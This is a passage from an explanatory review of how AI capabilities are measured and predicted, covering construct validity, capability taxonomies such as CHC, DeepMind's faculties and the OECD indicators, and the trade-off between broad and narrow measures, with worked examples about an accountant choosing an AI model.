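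An average success rate leaves this relation out. To illustrate the problem, Voudouris and colleagues imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without knowing anything about heat. They dip eight things into it, including tubes of unknown liquids with a mark on the side, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight react, so they record the tea's temperature as 62.5%. Hotter tea would tend to get a higher score, but a different collection of objects would give a different number, and they couldn't use the score to predict whether the tea would melt a candle. They think a score of 62.5% on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, has much the same defects as a measure of mathematical capability.

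For example, suppose that two models each attempt 400 arithmetic problems, 100 of each length.

| Steps in the problem | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65% |
| 2 | 90% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% |
| 8 | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The averages give no reason to prefer either model, but an accountant whose calculations mostly take two steps should choose model A, and one whose calculations mostly take eight should choose model B.

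Item response theory also relates success to difficulty, but Voudouris and colleagues object to how AI researchers normally use it. Researchers estimate difficulty only from which models fail which items, so two items can have the same difficulty for different reasons, and nobody learns how to write another equally hard item. The estimates also shift when researchers add or remove models, although a model's capability can't depend on which other models took the test. Researchers can reduce this shift by estimating the difficulties once and reusing them, but they still won't know what makes the items difficult.

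The formula can be used for prediction. Psychologists who study memory can predict from theory which lists people will find harder to recall, and an extension of the formula, the linear logistic test model, calculates an item's difficulty from its features. If each extra step added 0.5 to the difficulty, for example, an evaluator could estimate the difficulty of a ten-step problem that no model had attempted.

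A dispositional definition also has to specify which system has the capability. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind safety filters to a wine glass in a protective box, which makes the glass less likely to break but no less fragile. For the accountant, a model with a calculator and the same model without one are different systems, and their success rates may fall at different points as the figures get longer.

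The approach's main weakness is that nobody has a mature theory of which features make tasks hard for language models, as Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge. They hope to extrapolate from measured demands to higher ones, as engineers estimate a material's strength without testing it until it breaks. But a model's success rate might fall gradually on tasks of up to eight steps and then collapse at twelve, and an evaluator who had assumed a smooth curve would greatly overestimate the model's success at twelve steps.

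### From an olympiad score to "can reason"

Salaudeen and colleagues developed a framework for deciding what evidence a claim needs. An evaluator first asks whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct, and then whether the test measured that same thing. If it didn't, the evaluator asks whether the inference depends on a construct in between. The answers determine which of five kinds of validity need the most attention: content, external, criterion, construct and consequential.

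Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The most modest claim is that it can solve about 75% of olympiad problems. The test directly measured what the claim is about, so the evaluator mainly needs content validity (the 20 problems cover the olympiad's usual range) and external validity (the result holds under other conditions). With only 20 problems, the standard error is about ten percentage points.

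A claim about linear algebra questions from a textbook concerns a different criterion, so it also needs criterion validity. The evaluator could give both tests to a range of models and check whether the olympiad score predicts the textbook score. If it does so reliably, the olympiad score may be valid for this purpose even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is. Salaudeen and colleagues take this view from the educational measurement researchers Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen.

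The claim that the model can reason is about a construct and needs all five kinds of validity. The first problem is content validity, because human reasoning includes common sense, adapting to new circumstances and thinking about one's own thinking, and olympiad problems reveal little about these. The evaluator can either add other tests or narrow the claim to mathematical reasoning.

To have construct validity, a test of reasoning should reflect the parts that reasoning is supposed to have (structural validity). The evaluator could check convergent validity by comparing the scores with experts' assessments of the model's work. To check discriminant validity, the evaluator would have to rule out memory as the explanation for the scores, because a model that had seen the solutions during training could get full marks without reasoning. The evaluator might therefore try the model on newly written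 problems.

To test criterion validity, the evaluator could check whether olympiad scores predict results on common-sense reasoning tests. External validity would require the model to do well when the problems come in other formats. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the claim. Developers might concentrate on olympiad problems and neglect other kinds of reasoning, or employers might replace staff with a model that can't do their jobs.

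Most of this evidence has to come from outside the olympiad, so getting 20 out of 20 would do little to support "can reason".

Salaudeen and colleagues reach a similar verdict on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts. They found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that scores on it agree with other tests of reasoning, and they doubt that it separates reasoning from specialist knowledge. They acknowledge that their ratings of the evidence are subjective, so another evaluator might be more lenient. They also think that claims about constructs require an explicit nomological network, and that AI researchers don't have one yet.

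### Clear definitions that predict nothing

Better definitions improve prediction only if raters agree on how much of a capability a task demands and the model's success depends on that demand. Clearer definitions help only with agreement. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use "aggressiveness" differently. One means open attacks on other people, while the other includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Two raters with such different ideas of reasoning would give the same tax return different scores, and the average of their ratings would be hard to use. But raters can also agree perfectly about something that has no bearing on whether the model succeeds, such as whether the taxpayer's surname begins with a vowel.

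A test can have a clear procedure and still measure nothing of interest. Borsboom invented an example whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130, which produces scores that look like IQs.

A more realistic danger is that a definition predicts well for some models and badly for others. In the table above, the number of steps is equally well defined for both models. If an evaluator used it alone to predict which of the 400 problems each model would solve, the AUROC would be 0.91 for model A but 0.53 for model B, little better than guessing. Model B's mistakes must have some other cause, such as misreading the question. The evaluator would have to find a different demand to predict them, because rewriting the definition of a step wouldn't help.

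A definition can also be useful before anyone knows whether it is right. Voudouris and colleagues argue that early researchers on heat made progress despite their mistaken theories because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. The "manipulation of words" definition was wrong too, but it was specific enough to rule out a wordless block test, so the researcher could discover the error. If the researcher had called the factor "general mental skill", almost any result would have fitted. The best argument for clear definitions may be that they make bad predictions much easier to notice, even though they don't guarantee good ones.

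### Predicting without constructs

The accountant could skip definitions. A programmer could train an assessor on several thousand old returns and a record of which ones the model got right, so that it predicts success directly from the text of a return. Nobody would need to know which patterns the assessor used.

Cronbach and Meehl accept that this sort of prediction can work. A worker's score on a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even if the employer doesn't care whether the worker can manipulate blocks. A black-box model may well be the best choice for a firm whose clients' affairs are much the same every year. It can use patterns no theorist has thought of, and the firm can check the model's forecasts against results.

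If a new tax law comes in or the firm takes on its first farmer, the old patterns may no longer hold, and the accountant can't tell which ones will. Someone with a tested definition of quantitative reasoning can at least examine the farmer's return and judge whether it requires more quantitative reasoning than the returns the model usually gets right.

A black box is also less useful for deciding what to do next. If it forecasts a 30% chance of success, the accountant can't tell whether the return is too long, in which case splitting it up might work, or whether it involves an obscure rule that the model gets wrong. With a separate estimate for each demand, the accountant could try the right remedy first.

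Finally, a black-box predictor needs past results to learn from, and for some tasks there can't be any. For example, nobody should test whether a model can design a working virus by asking it to design one. Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring how well the model performs on harmless tasks that make similar demands, and extrapolating from those. This depends entirely on defining the shared demands correctly, which they regard as the main scientific challenge.

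Definitions and statistical learning can also be combined. Zhou and colleagues, for example, train their assessors on ratings of what each item demands. A researcher can test whether the ratings add anything by comparing such an assessor with one trained on the raw text. Familiar tasks are a poor test because an assessor with enough past results can learn to find in the text whatever the raters noticed. The ratings are more likely to help on tasks unlike any in those past results.

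## Which taxonomies of AI capabilities exist, and how were they built?

Rating what a tax return demands requires a list of demands to choose from. Researchers have published several such lists since 2019, most of which borrow heavily from psychology. The lists differ in what they include and how precisely they define it, and most were published without any test of how well they predict what a model will do.

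### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

Psychologists built the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory from more than a century of factor analyses of human test scores. People who do well at completing number series also tend to do well at spotting the rule behind a pattern of shapes, so psychologists infer a common ability, which they call fluid reasoning. People with strong fluid reasoning also tend to have good memories and large vocabularies, which suggests a general factor above the separate abilities.

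The theory therefore has three levels. The general factor is at the top, above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and auditory processing. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as induction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests have adopted CHC over the past three decades.

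In October 2025, McGrew and a large group of AI researchers applied the theory to machines in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. It divides this into ten domains worth 10 points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

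Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, many of them adapted from tests for people, rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do them. To test working memory, an evaluator might ask a model to pick the nonsense words out of a short list and put them in alphabetical order. To test for hallucination, the evaluator might ask how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never happened. The researchers accept that two evaluators could give the same model different scores.

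GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage.

These totals depend on how the list divides capabilities into domains. Three of the ten domains are kinds of memory, and GPT-5 scored only 8 out of 30 points on them. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted memory as one domain and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, the same results would have given GPT-5 a total of about 65%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related point that the evidence for CHC in humans doesn't cover the choices AI researchers make when they adapt the tests and set the weights.

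Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a model's whole profile of scores, because a model that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would be like a person with amnesia. They also say their score does not directly predict which work AI will automate.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published another taxonomy based on human thinking in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence than test scores, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients. Studies of patients can separate abilities that rise and fall together in healthy people. If a brain injury damages one ability but spares another, the two are probably distinct.

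The taxonomy has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing habitual responses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. An appendix divides all ten into narrower abilities, from detecting the edges of objects to negotiating.

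Hendrycks and colleagues also have ten headings, but the two lists overlap little. Hendrycks and colleagues classify planning as reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classify it as an executive function. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed a tenth of the total score. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they want evaluators to measure it separately.

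Burnell and colleagues propose a test protocol with three stages:

- Evaluators give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party audit the results.
- A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
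- Evaluators calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the results as a profile.

Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, give three imaginary examples of profiles but have not yet profiled any real systems. There are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition, so they announced a competition to build the missing ones.

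A percentile is easy to understand, but the accountant can't use it, or a benchmark average, to predict which tax returns a system will get right. Percentiles also can't separate two systems that both beat everyone. Burnell and colleagues mention item response theory as a better way to calculate the scores, which could help if evaluators also reported the difficulty of the tasks.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the taxonomy's ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. For instance, a system that can't plan would probably struggle with long projects. They acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and that companies should test a system on the actual work before deploying it.

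### Fourteen abilities for people, animals and machines

A list of abilities derived only from humans can group abilities that a machine would have separately. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hernández-Orallo explains that two quite different abilities may be put under one heading just because they correlate in humans. Two similar abilities may also be listed separately because people use different parts of the brain for them.

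In 2019, Hernández-Orallo and the philosopher Karina Vold therefore combined the broad abilities from CHC, the main topics of research on animal cognition, the subject areas of a leading AI journal, and two earlier lists of what a general AI should be able to do. They grouped synonyms and related terms until the list was a manageable length.

They kept two abilities separate if a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. This left 14 abilities: memory, sensorimotor interaction, visual processing, auditory processing, attention and search, planning, language comprehension and expression, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, learning and abstraction, quantitative and logical reasoning, understanding other minds, and metacognition. They dropped CHC's processing speed because they didn't consider it a proper ability.

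The word "conceivably" makes this criterion easy to meet. A model could conceivably have knowledge without reasoning ability, or the reverse, although separating the two barely improved Desai and colleagues' predictions. But that result only covers existing models. If a developer built a model that reasons well and knows very little, predictions based on a taxonomy that merged the two would be poor. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's longer list reduces this risk.

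Hernández-Orallo also recommends giving each ability a rubric, a set of written instructions for deciding whether a task requires it. A rater can then use the definition without analysing any scores. Researchers have used expert judgements to link the 14 abilities to both AI benchmarks and occupations. They couldn't combine the benchmark scores, because 90% on one test isn't comparable with 570 points on another and different systems held the records. Instead, they counted papers and news articles about each benchmark. These counts show which abilities researchers are working on, but not whether a given model will succeed at a job.

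### The OECD's levels

A tax return with only a salary and one with foreign income both require quantitative reasoning, so knowing that a return requires this skill isn't enough to predict whether a model will complete the return correctly. The OECD addressed this by asking experts to describe levels of each capability, and released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025.

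The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes nine scales. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Three scales concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, object manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (with critical thinking) and memory (with knowledge and learning). Each scale has five levels, from things AI could do long ago (level 1) to everything people can do (level 5).

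On the OECD's creativity scale, adapting a recipe is level 1, a funny and suitable wedding speech is level 4, and an internationally bestselling autobiography is level 5. On the problem-solving scale, level 1 problems are stated in precise terms, such as equations, and level 3 problems in everyday language. At level 4, the AI has to notice the problem for itself. By these descriptions, an accounting task would be around level 1 if it meant filling in a form from a list of figures, and around level 3 if it meant working from a client's rambling email.

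Each scale combines several things that don't always go together. The experts put both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT had a good memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body but was worse at solving social problems. Nobody could predict from "level 2" which would be better at comforting a lonely person by text message. The accountant example has the same problem, because the experts thought language models could understand problems at level 3 but could solve only the kinds found at level 1.

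The experts also relied on their judgement where there were no good tests, and they didn't always agree. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, hallucination disappears at level 5 of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, but AI can critically evaluate its own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD says it may need to make the scales more consistent.

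All nine ratings were 2 or 3 in November 2024, partly because the experts used the lower levels for what AI could already do and the upper levels for what was still difficult for it. Models have improved a great deal in the two years since. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

In a May 2026 paper, the OECD used the indicators to estimate which occupations AI is most likely to affect over the next five to ten years. It compared the level AI has reached on each scale with the level each occupation requires. AI came closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and was furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve contextual judgement and responsibility. It is too early to check this forecast, and the OECD notes that the effects will also depend on regulation and how quickly employers adopt AI.

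### AI Construct Lexis and the Cognitive Atlas

Researchers could also start from the constructs they already study and map how these relate. In *AI Construct Lexis*, Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues plan to connect constructs such as reasoning or bias with the instruments that measure them, such as benchmarks and user surveys, and the behaviours they are supposed to explain. They hope these connections will eventually form a nomological network for AI, which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues said the field lacked.

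Their inspiration is the Cognitive Atlas, which Russell Poldrack and colleagues described in 2011. It is an online catalogue of mental processes and the tasks that psychologists and neuroscientists use to study them. Such a catalogue can show that two laboratories use different tasks to study what they both call "working memory", or that they use the same task and call it different things.

AI Construct Lexis was still under development in February 2026. Its website had a demonstration based on papers from NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference, with more details promised.

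The demonstration maps the network "implied" by those papers, so it shows what researchers believe or assume about their constructs. If fifty papers treat success on mathematics problems as a sign of reasoning, the map will connect the two whether or not the assumption is correct. The papers may also define their constructs vaguely or not at all, as Bean and colleagues found with many benchmarks. The map could still be very useful for finding disagreements. To predict model behaviour from it, researchers would first have to check its connections against how models actually behave.

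### How the taxonomies compare

| Taxonomy | Constructs | Levels | Tests of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo | 14 abilities | None; raters decide whether a task needs an ability | None on individual tasks |
| OECD | 9 capabilities | Five for each capability | A trial of one scale |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 domains | None; models earn points for tasks | None |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 faculties | None; percentiles of a human sample | None yet |
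| Salaudeen and colleagues (AI Construct Lexis) | No fixed number | None | None yet |
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 scales | Several for each scale | Yes, on new questions |

The OECD's trial concerned its scale for metacognition and critical thinking. Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote the scale, defined its levels by what a task requires, without mentioning people or AI. They then estimated the level of each question in three benchmarks and compared these levels with how well language models had answered. Most of the other OECD scales describe what an AI system can do at each level. The difference matters for prediction because a rater can apply Hernández-Orallo and Chen's descriptions directly to a new task, as with Zhou and colleagues' scales.

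The number of constructs in a taxonomy is a poor guide to its detail. Hendrycks and colleagues divide their ten domains into dozens of narrower abilities, so a researcher could count one construct (the AGI score), ten or several dozen in the same taxonomy. To test fairly whether fewer constructs predict better, researchers have to state which level of the hierarchy they use.

### What counts as memory?

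Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant on Monday that a client's daughter has moved out, so the client can no longer claim a tax allowance for her. On Thursday the accountant opens a new conversation and asks the assistant to complete the client's return. The assistant's model learns nothing after training, but the assistant saves notes from each conversation and can search them. Will it leave out the allowance?

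Hendrycks and colleagues would probably predict that it won't. Their definition of storage requires a system to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, and they gave GPT-5 a score of zero for this. They regard searching a database, or feeding old conversations back to the model, as workarounds that hide the weakness. If the notes are reliable, their prediction is too pessimistic. But they also expect that feeding the model long stretches of old text will fail on jobs that involve days or weeks of accumulated information. The accountant could easily check whether the assistant makes more mistakes with clients who have longer histories.

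Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to keep track of information over time, by any mechanism. They test a whole system with its built-in tools, so the notes would count as memory. To leave out the allowance, the assistant would need episodic memory to retain what the accountant said on Monday and prospective memory to act on it at the right moment on Thursday. An assistant that had scored well on both should succeed. If it had the note but didn't think to look, the accountant would know that prospective memory was the problem. But Burnell and colleagues worry that tools can confuse the results. For example, if a system looks up historical events online, a history quiz measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

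The OECD rates knowledge, learning and memory on a single scale, and its experts put the best AI at level 3. They give financial accounting as an example of level 1 because it involves precise record keeping, so an accountant's AI assistant should find the job easy. But learning gradually from contact with other people is at level 4, so the assistant should fail if the job requires this. The accountant would have to decide which description fits the job. The rating also applies to the best AI in general, so a particular product may fall short of it.

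These predictions differ mainly because the taxonomies treat the notes differently. The accountant uses the whole assistant, so Burnell and colleagues' boundary suits this job best. A software company deciding whether to build an assistant around the same model would learn more from Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, which would show that the model needs help to remember anything.

### Do human categories fit machines?

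All these taxonomies use words first used to describe people, and the words may not suit machines. A psychologist can learn a lot from a short puzzle test because someone who can solve one kind of unfamiliar puzzle can usually solve other kinds too. But Hernández-Orallo notes that AI researchers built programs that excelled at IQ test problems and could do nothing else.

Hernández-Orallo wrote this before ChatGPT, and today's language models can do many things besides IQ tests. But their abilities still don't go together the way people's do. A person with full marks for mathematics would almost certainly be able to remember a conversation from yesterday, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as an open question whether adapted human tests measure the same property in a machine. Attempts to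 fit the factors found in human test scores to models' scores have had little success so far.

Burnell and colleagues accept that parts of human thinking may be irrelevant to AI, and that machines may have abilities people lack. For instance, they added "text perception" to their list because a language model takes in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or feel it.

The main argument for human categories is that people understand them. The OECD says that benchmark results mean little to anyone outside the field, and that even AI researchers can't tell how they relate to real work. Human abilities change slowly, so a scale based on them should remain useful as benchmarks are replaced. People also already describe jobs in terms of these abilities. An accountant who reads that a model is poor at remembering what clients said can start keeping better notes, but couldn't do much with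 a low score on "factor 3", even if factor 3 predicted mistakes more accurately.

This is a good argument for describing tasks in human terms, since a tax return requires arithmetic and knowledge of the law whoever fills it in. It gives much weaker support for assuming that abilities are related to one another in machines as they are in people. Researchers can only find out whether they are by testing machines.

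People can also misunderstand familiar words without realising it. If a company advertises a model as having an "excellent memory" because it can quote from a 300-page document, an accountant may reasonably expect it to remember a personal detail about a client days later. Specifying how long the model must retain information, and whether it may use notes, would prevent this mistake and keep the definition easy to understand.

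## When do a few broad constructs predict better than many narrow tests?

Suppose an evaluator can ask each AI model only 1,000 questions. If all of them are about tax returns, the evaluator will learn precisely how well each model does tax but very little about its other work. If the questions are spread evenly across fifty kinds of office work, only 20 will be about tax, but the overall average will be a rough guide to how well each model does all fifty.

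A broad measure predicts many outcomes moderately well (bandwidth), while a narrow measure predicts a few outcomes more accurately (fidelity). Psychologists call this the bandwidth-fidelity trade-off and credit it to Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who discussed it in 1957.

### Bookkeeping and farm tax returns

The trade-off is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Let g be a general ability that helps a model with everything, and s a specific ability that helps it with only one kind of work. Both are standardised, so each has a variance of 1 across models, and they are independent of each other. A model's performance at bookkeeping is

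0.8g + 0.4s + noise

The noise stands for luck and everything else, and the total variance is 1. Squaring the weights gives g 64% of the variance and s 16%, which leaves 20% for noise. A perfect measure of g would therefore explain 64% of the variance between models.

The evaluator might instead use a bookkeeping test with the same weights and independent noise. The test and the job share 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 of their variance, so they correlate at 0.80, and the test explains 0.80² = 64%, the same as g alone. The narrow test measures s as well as g, but its noise cancels the advantage. Together, the two measures explain 71%, because an evaluator who knows g can subtract its contribution from the test score, and the remainder contains some information about s.

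Tax returns for farmers might depend more on specialist knowledge:

0.6g + 0.7s + noise

Here, s is the specific ability for farm returns. A perfect measure of g now explains only 36% of the variance, while a matching test of farm returns explains 0.85², or 72%.

Nobody has a perfect measure of g, but an average of many tests comes close. Suppose twelve tests of different kinds of work all have the same weights as the bookkeeping test, each with its own s. Their average would explain 61% of the variance in bookkeeping even if none of them included bookkeeping, because the specific abilities and the noise mostly cancel out. AI benchmarks are probably more like these tests than like the farm returns, since a general factor affects most of them.

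### Short tests and small samples

If the matching tests above have 100 questions each, cutting them to 25 quadruples the variance of their noise. The weights on g and s stay the same.

| Predictor | Variance explained in bookkeeping | Variance explained in farm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure of g | 64% | 36% |
| Matching test, 100 questions | 64% | 72% |
| Matching test, 25 questions | 40% | 50% |
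| Matching test, 10 questions | 23% | 31% |

The farm test needs at least 13 questions to beat the broad measure. The bookkeeping test needs more than 100.

These calculations assume the evaluator already knows how much weight to give each predictor. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the weights from models whose job performance is known, and there may be few of them. Desai and colleagues had 53 models and 56 benchmarks. With at least as many tests as models, an ordinary regression can usually reproduce every past result exactly, even if the test scores are random numbers, so a perfect fit to old models is no evidence that it will predict a new one well.

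Suppose that 30 narrow tests together contain all the available information about bookkeeping. With unlimited data, they would explain 80% of the variance, and the rest would be noise. If the evaluator has only 50 models to learn from and the scores are normally distributed, an ordinary regression on the 30 tests would explain about 46% of the variance among new models, while a regression on g alone would explain about 62%. With 40 tests and the same 50 models, the forecasts would be worse than predicting the average for every model. With 500 models, however, the 30 tests would explain 79% and g would explain 64%.

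Penalised regression can reduce this problem by keeping each weight close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger one. This makes a long list of tests much safer to use, but it can't supply information that is missing from the data on 50 models.

### General ability and job performance

Employers have long used ability tests to choose staff, so psychologists have a lot of evidence about g and specific abilities at work. Ree and Earles concluded in 1991 that predicting how well people do in training takes "not much more than g", and a follow-up in 1994 reached the same conclusion about job performance. *General mental ability in the world of work* similarly reports that combinations of specific aptitudes, weighted to suit each job, predicted performance no better than general ability alone.

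Nye, Ma and Wee (2022), in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, argue that the early studies had little chance of finding that narrow abilities improve prediction, because they mostly tested abilities closely related to g. The ASVAB, the entrance test for the US armed forces, covers verbal, quantitative and spatial ability. In one analysis, all but two of its subtests had weights above 0.79 on a single general factor. A subtest with a weight of 0.79 shares 62% of its variance with g, and part of the rest is noise, so it can add little to a prediction based on g. The ASVAB no longer includes those two subtests, presumably because its developers wanted a more efficient measure of g. A later study of the shortened test found that the narrow abilities added nothing to predictions of training performance.

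Other abilities added more. Nye and colleagues cite Nye's 2020 study of Navy pilots, in which tests of abilities such as visual processing, auditory processing and speed explained a further 8% to 10% of the variance in training performance. Those tests also depended on physical coordination, so the study couldn't show which ability was responsible. Their 2022 paper therefore combined results from many studies and covered a wider range of abilities. It found that the abilities least correlated with g added substantially to predictions of how well people did in training, how well they performed their tasks and how much they did beyond their formal duties.

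Nye and colleagues describe research from 2009 in which combinations of ASVAB subtests with different content predicted performance about equally well. People who do well on the subtest that matches a job usually do well on the others too, so an employer choosing accountants might gain little from testing quantitative ability in particular.

AI evaluators could repeat the mistake made with the ASVAB. If they drop every benchmark that doesn't correlate well with the rest, each remaining benchmark will add little information beyond the average, and they may wrongly conclude that one number is enough.

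### Broad and narrow personality traits

Personality researchers have had a similar argument. Many describe people using the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each is an average of narrower traits called facets. Conscientiousness, for example, includes order and self-discipline.

Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, argued that employers should use broad traits to predict overall job performance. They attributed the supposed advantages of narrow traits mainly to statistical artefacts.

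Broad measures are well suited to broad outcomes. Suppose a job has ten tasks, each with the same weights as the farm returns (0.6 on g and 0.7 on s) but a different s. The specific abilities mostly cancel out in the worker's average performance, so a perfect measure of g explains 85% of the variance in the job as a whole. A test that matches one task explains 72% of the variance in that task but only 39% of the variance in the whole job. Ten such tests would together explain 93%, but someone would have to write one for each task.

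*Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection* (Paunonen, Rothstein and Jackson, 1999) disagreed with Ones and Viswesvaran and recommended measures that each cover a single trait. *Big five factors and facets and the prediction of behavior* (Paunonen and Ashton, 2001) compared how well the Big Five and their facets predicted 40 kinds of behaviour. The facets predicted noticeably better even when the researchers used no more facets than broad traits, so their advantage can't be due only to there being more of them.

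Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *The finer details*, using data from 6,126 American adults. Each person answered a 60-question personality survey and reported on outcomes such as well-being, risky driving and heart disease. The researchers predicted 53 outcomes from the five broad traits, from 15 facets and from the 60 separate answers. They fitted each model to a random two-thirds of the data, tested it on the remaining third and repeated this 100 times.

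| Predictors | Number | Average variance explained in new data |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five traits | 5 | 16.6% |
| Facets | 15 | 18.0% |
| Single questions | 60 | 20.9% |

Single questions were the best predictors of 51 of the 53 outcomes. They also made the forecasts more specific: a forecast of one outcome was less likely to predict a different outcome as well. This would matter to an accountant choosing an AI model, because a broad score tends to rank the same one highest for tax, debugging and everything else.

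Stewart and colleagues also asked eleven people to rate how broad each outcome was, from risky driving (very specific) to life satisfaction (very broad). An outcome's breadth made no significant difference to how well any of the three sets predicted it. This result doesn't support the idea that broad traits are relatively better at predicting broad outcomes.

The ten-task example and the survey conflict less than they seem to, because the example compares a broad measure with one narrow test, whereas the survey used all 60 questions at once. Each broad trait is the average of 12 of those questions, so the full set contains all the information in the five traits. Each forecast also used data from at least 2,000 people, enough to estimate 60 weights fairly well. An AI researcher with 53 models could estimate them much less reliably. Even with that much survey data, the 60 questions explained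 only about four percentage points more of the variance than the five traits did.

Another limitation of the survey is that people reported both their personality and their outcomes, so some questions may predict an outcome because they ask about nearly the same thing. Feeling low on energy, for example, is closely related to feeling unwell.

### A taxonomy of self-regulation built from data

An AI taxonomy needs to predict performance in real work, and psychologists have tried to do something similar for self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. For *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues gave 522 people 22 surveys and 37 behavioural tasks. The surveys asked people about themselves, such as how impulsive they were, while the tasks measured what they did, such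 as how quickly they could stop themselves from responding.

The surveys produced 64 measures and the tasks produced 129. The survey measures barely correlated with the task measures, even when both were supposed to measure the same construct, such as impulsivity. The researchers therefore analysed the two sets separately, and reduced the survey measures to 12 factors and the task measures to five.

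They then used the factors to predict eight self-reported outcomes, including problem drinking, obesity and mental health. They tested each prediction on people whose results they hadn't used to build it. The survey factors explained 10% of the variance in outcomes on average (range 3% to 29%). The task factors explained 1% on average and at most 6%.

Noise doesn't fully explain why the tasks predicted so little. When 150 of the participants repeated all the tasks and surveys, individual task measures were much less consistent than survey measures. Combining the task measures into factors made them considerably more reliable, but the factors still predicted almost nothing. A taxonomy can therefore be short, consistent and sensibly named even if its constructs have little to do with the outcomes people care about.

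The tasks may have been too artificial, or they may have measured abilities that don't affect drinking or obesity. The surveys may also have had an unfair advantage, because someone who drinks heavily may conclude "I am impulsive" and say so, and that answer would partly repeat the outcome.

No single trait explained all the outcomes either. Emotional control alone was enough to predict mental health, while predicting binge drinking took four factors, including sensitivity to rewards and willingness to take social risks. Averaging all the measures into one "self-regulation score" would have hidden these differences. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded that self-regulation isn't a coherent construct.

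The study also gives some support to short lists. When the researchers used all the original measures instead of the factors, the overall results were similar, but overfitting became a serious problem. The forecasts were much more accurate for the people used to build them than for new people.

### Construct proliferation, and what merging can hide

Construct proliferation happens when researchers add constructs faster than anyone checks whether they differ from existing ones. *The BSSO Foundry* cites a review that found 6,079 concepts in 68 formal lists of social science concepts. Eisenberg and colleagues blame proliferation on isolated research traditions and a habit of inventing constructs to explain past results without testing what they predict. In their own data, measures of goal-setting, self-control, grit and thinking about the future all belonged largely to one factor.

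Merging tests that measure the same ability improves prediction. Suppose four laboratories each publish a 25-question bookkeeping test under a different name, and each test explains 40% of the variance in bookkeeping. The combined 100-question test explains 64%.

Merging tests that measure different things makes predictions worse. Suppose the evaluator averages the 100-question bookkeeping test and the 100-question test of farm returns, and the specific abilities behind them are independent. The average explains 55% of the variance in bookkeeping, down from 64%, and 60% of the variance in farm returns, down from 72%. Two tests are too few for the specific abilities to cancel out, so each test mostly adds noise to the forecast for the other task.

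People with the same broad score can also differ in ways that matter. Stewart and colleagues give the example of neuroticism, which is associated with both body weight and aggression. The link with weight often comes only from the impulsiveness facet, while the strongest link with aggression tends to come from the angry hostility facet. Two people could have the same neuroticism score but different likely problems, if one's score came from impulsiveness and the other's from hostility. In another study they cite, facets explained more than five times as much of the variance in body mass index as broad traits did.

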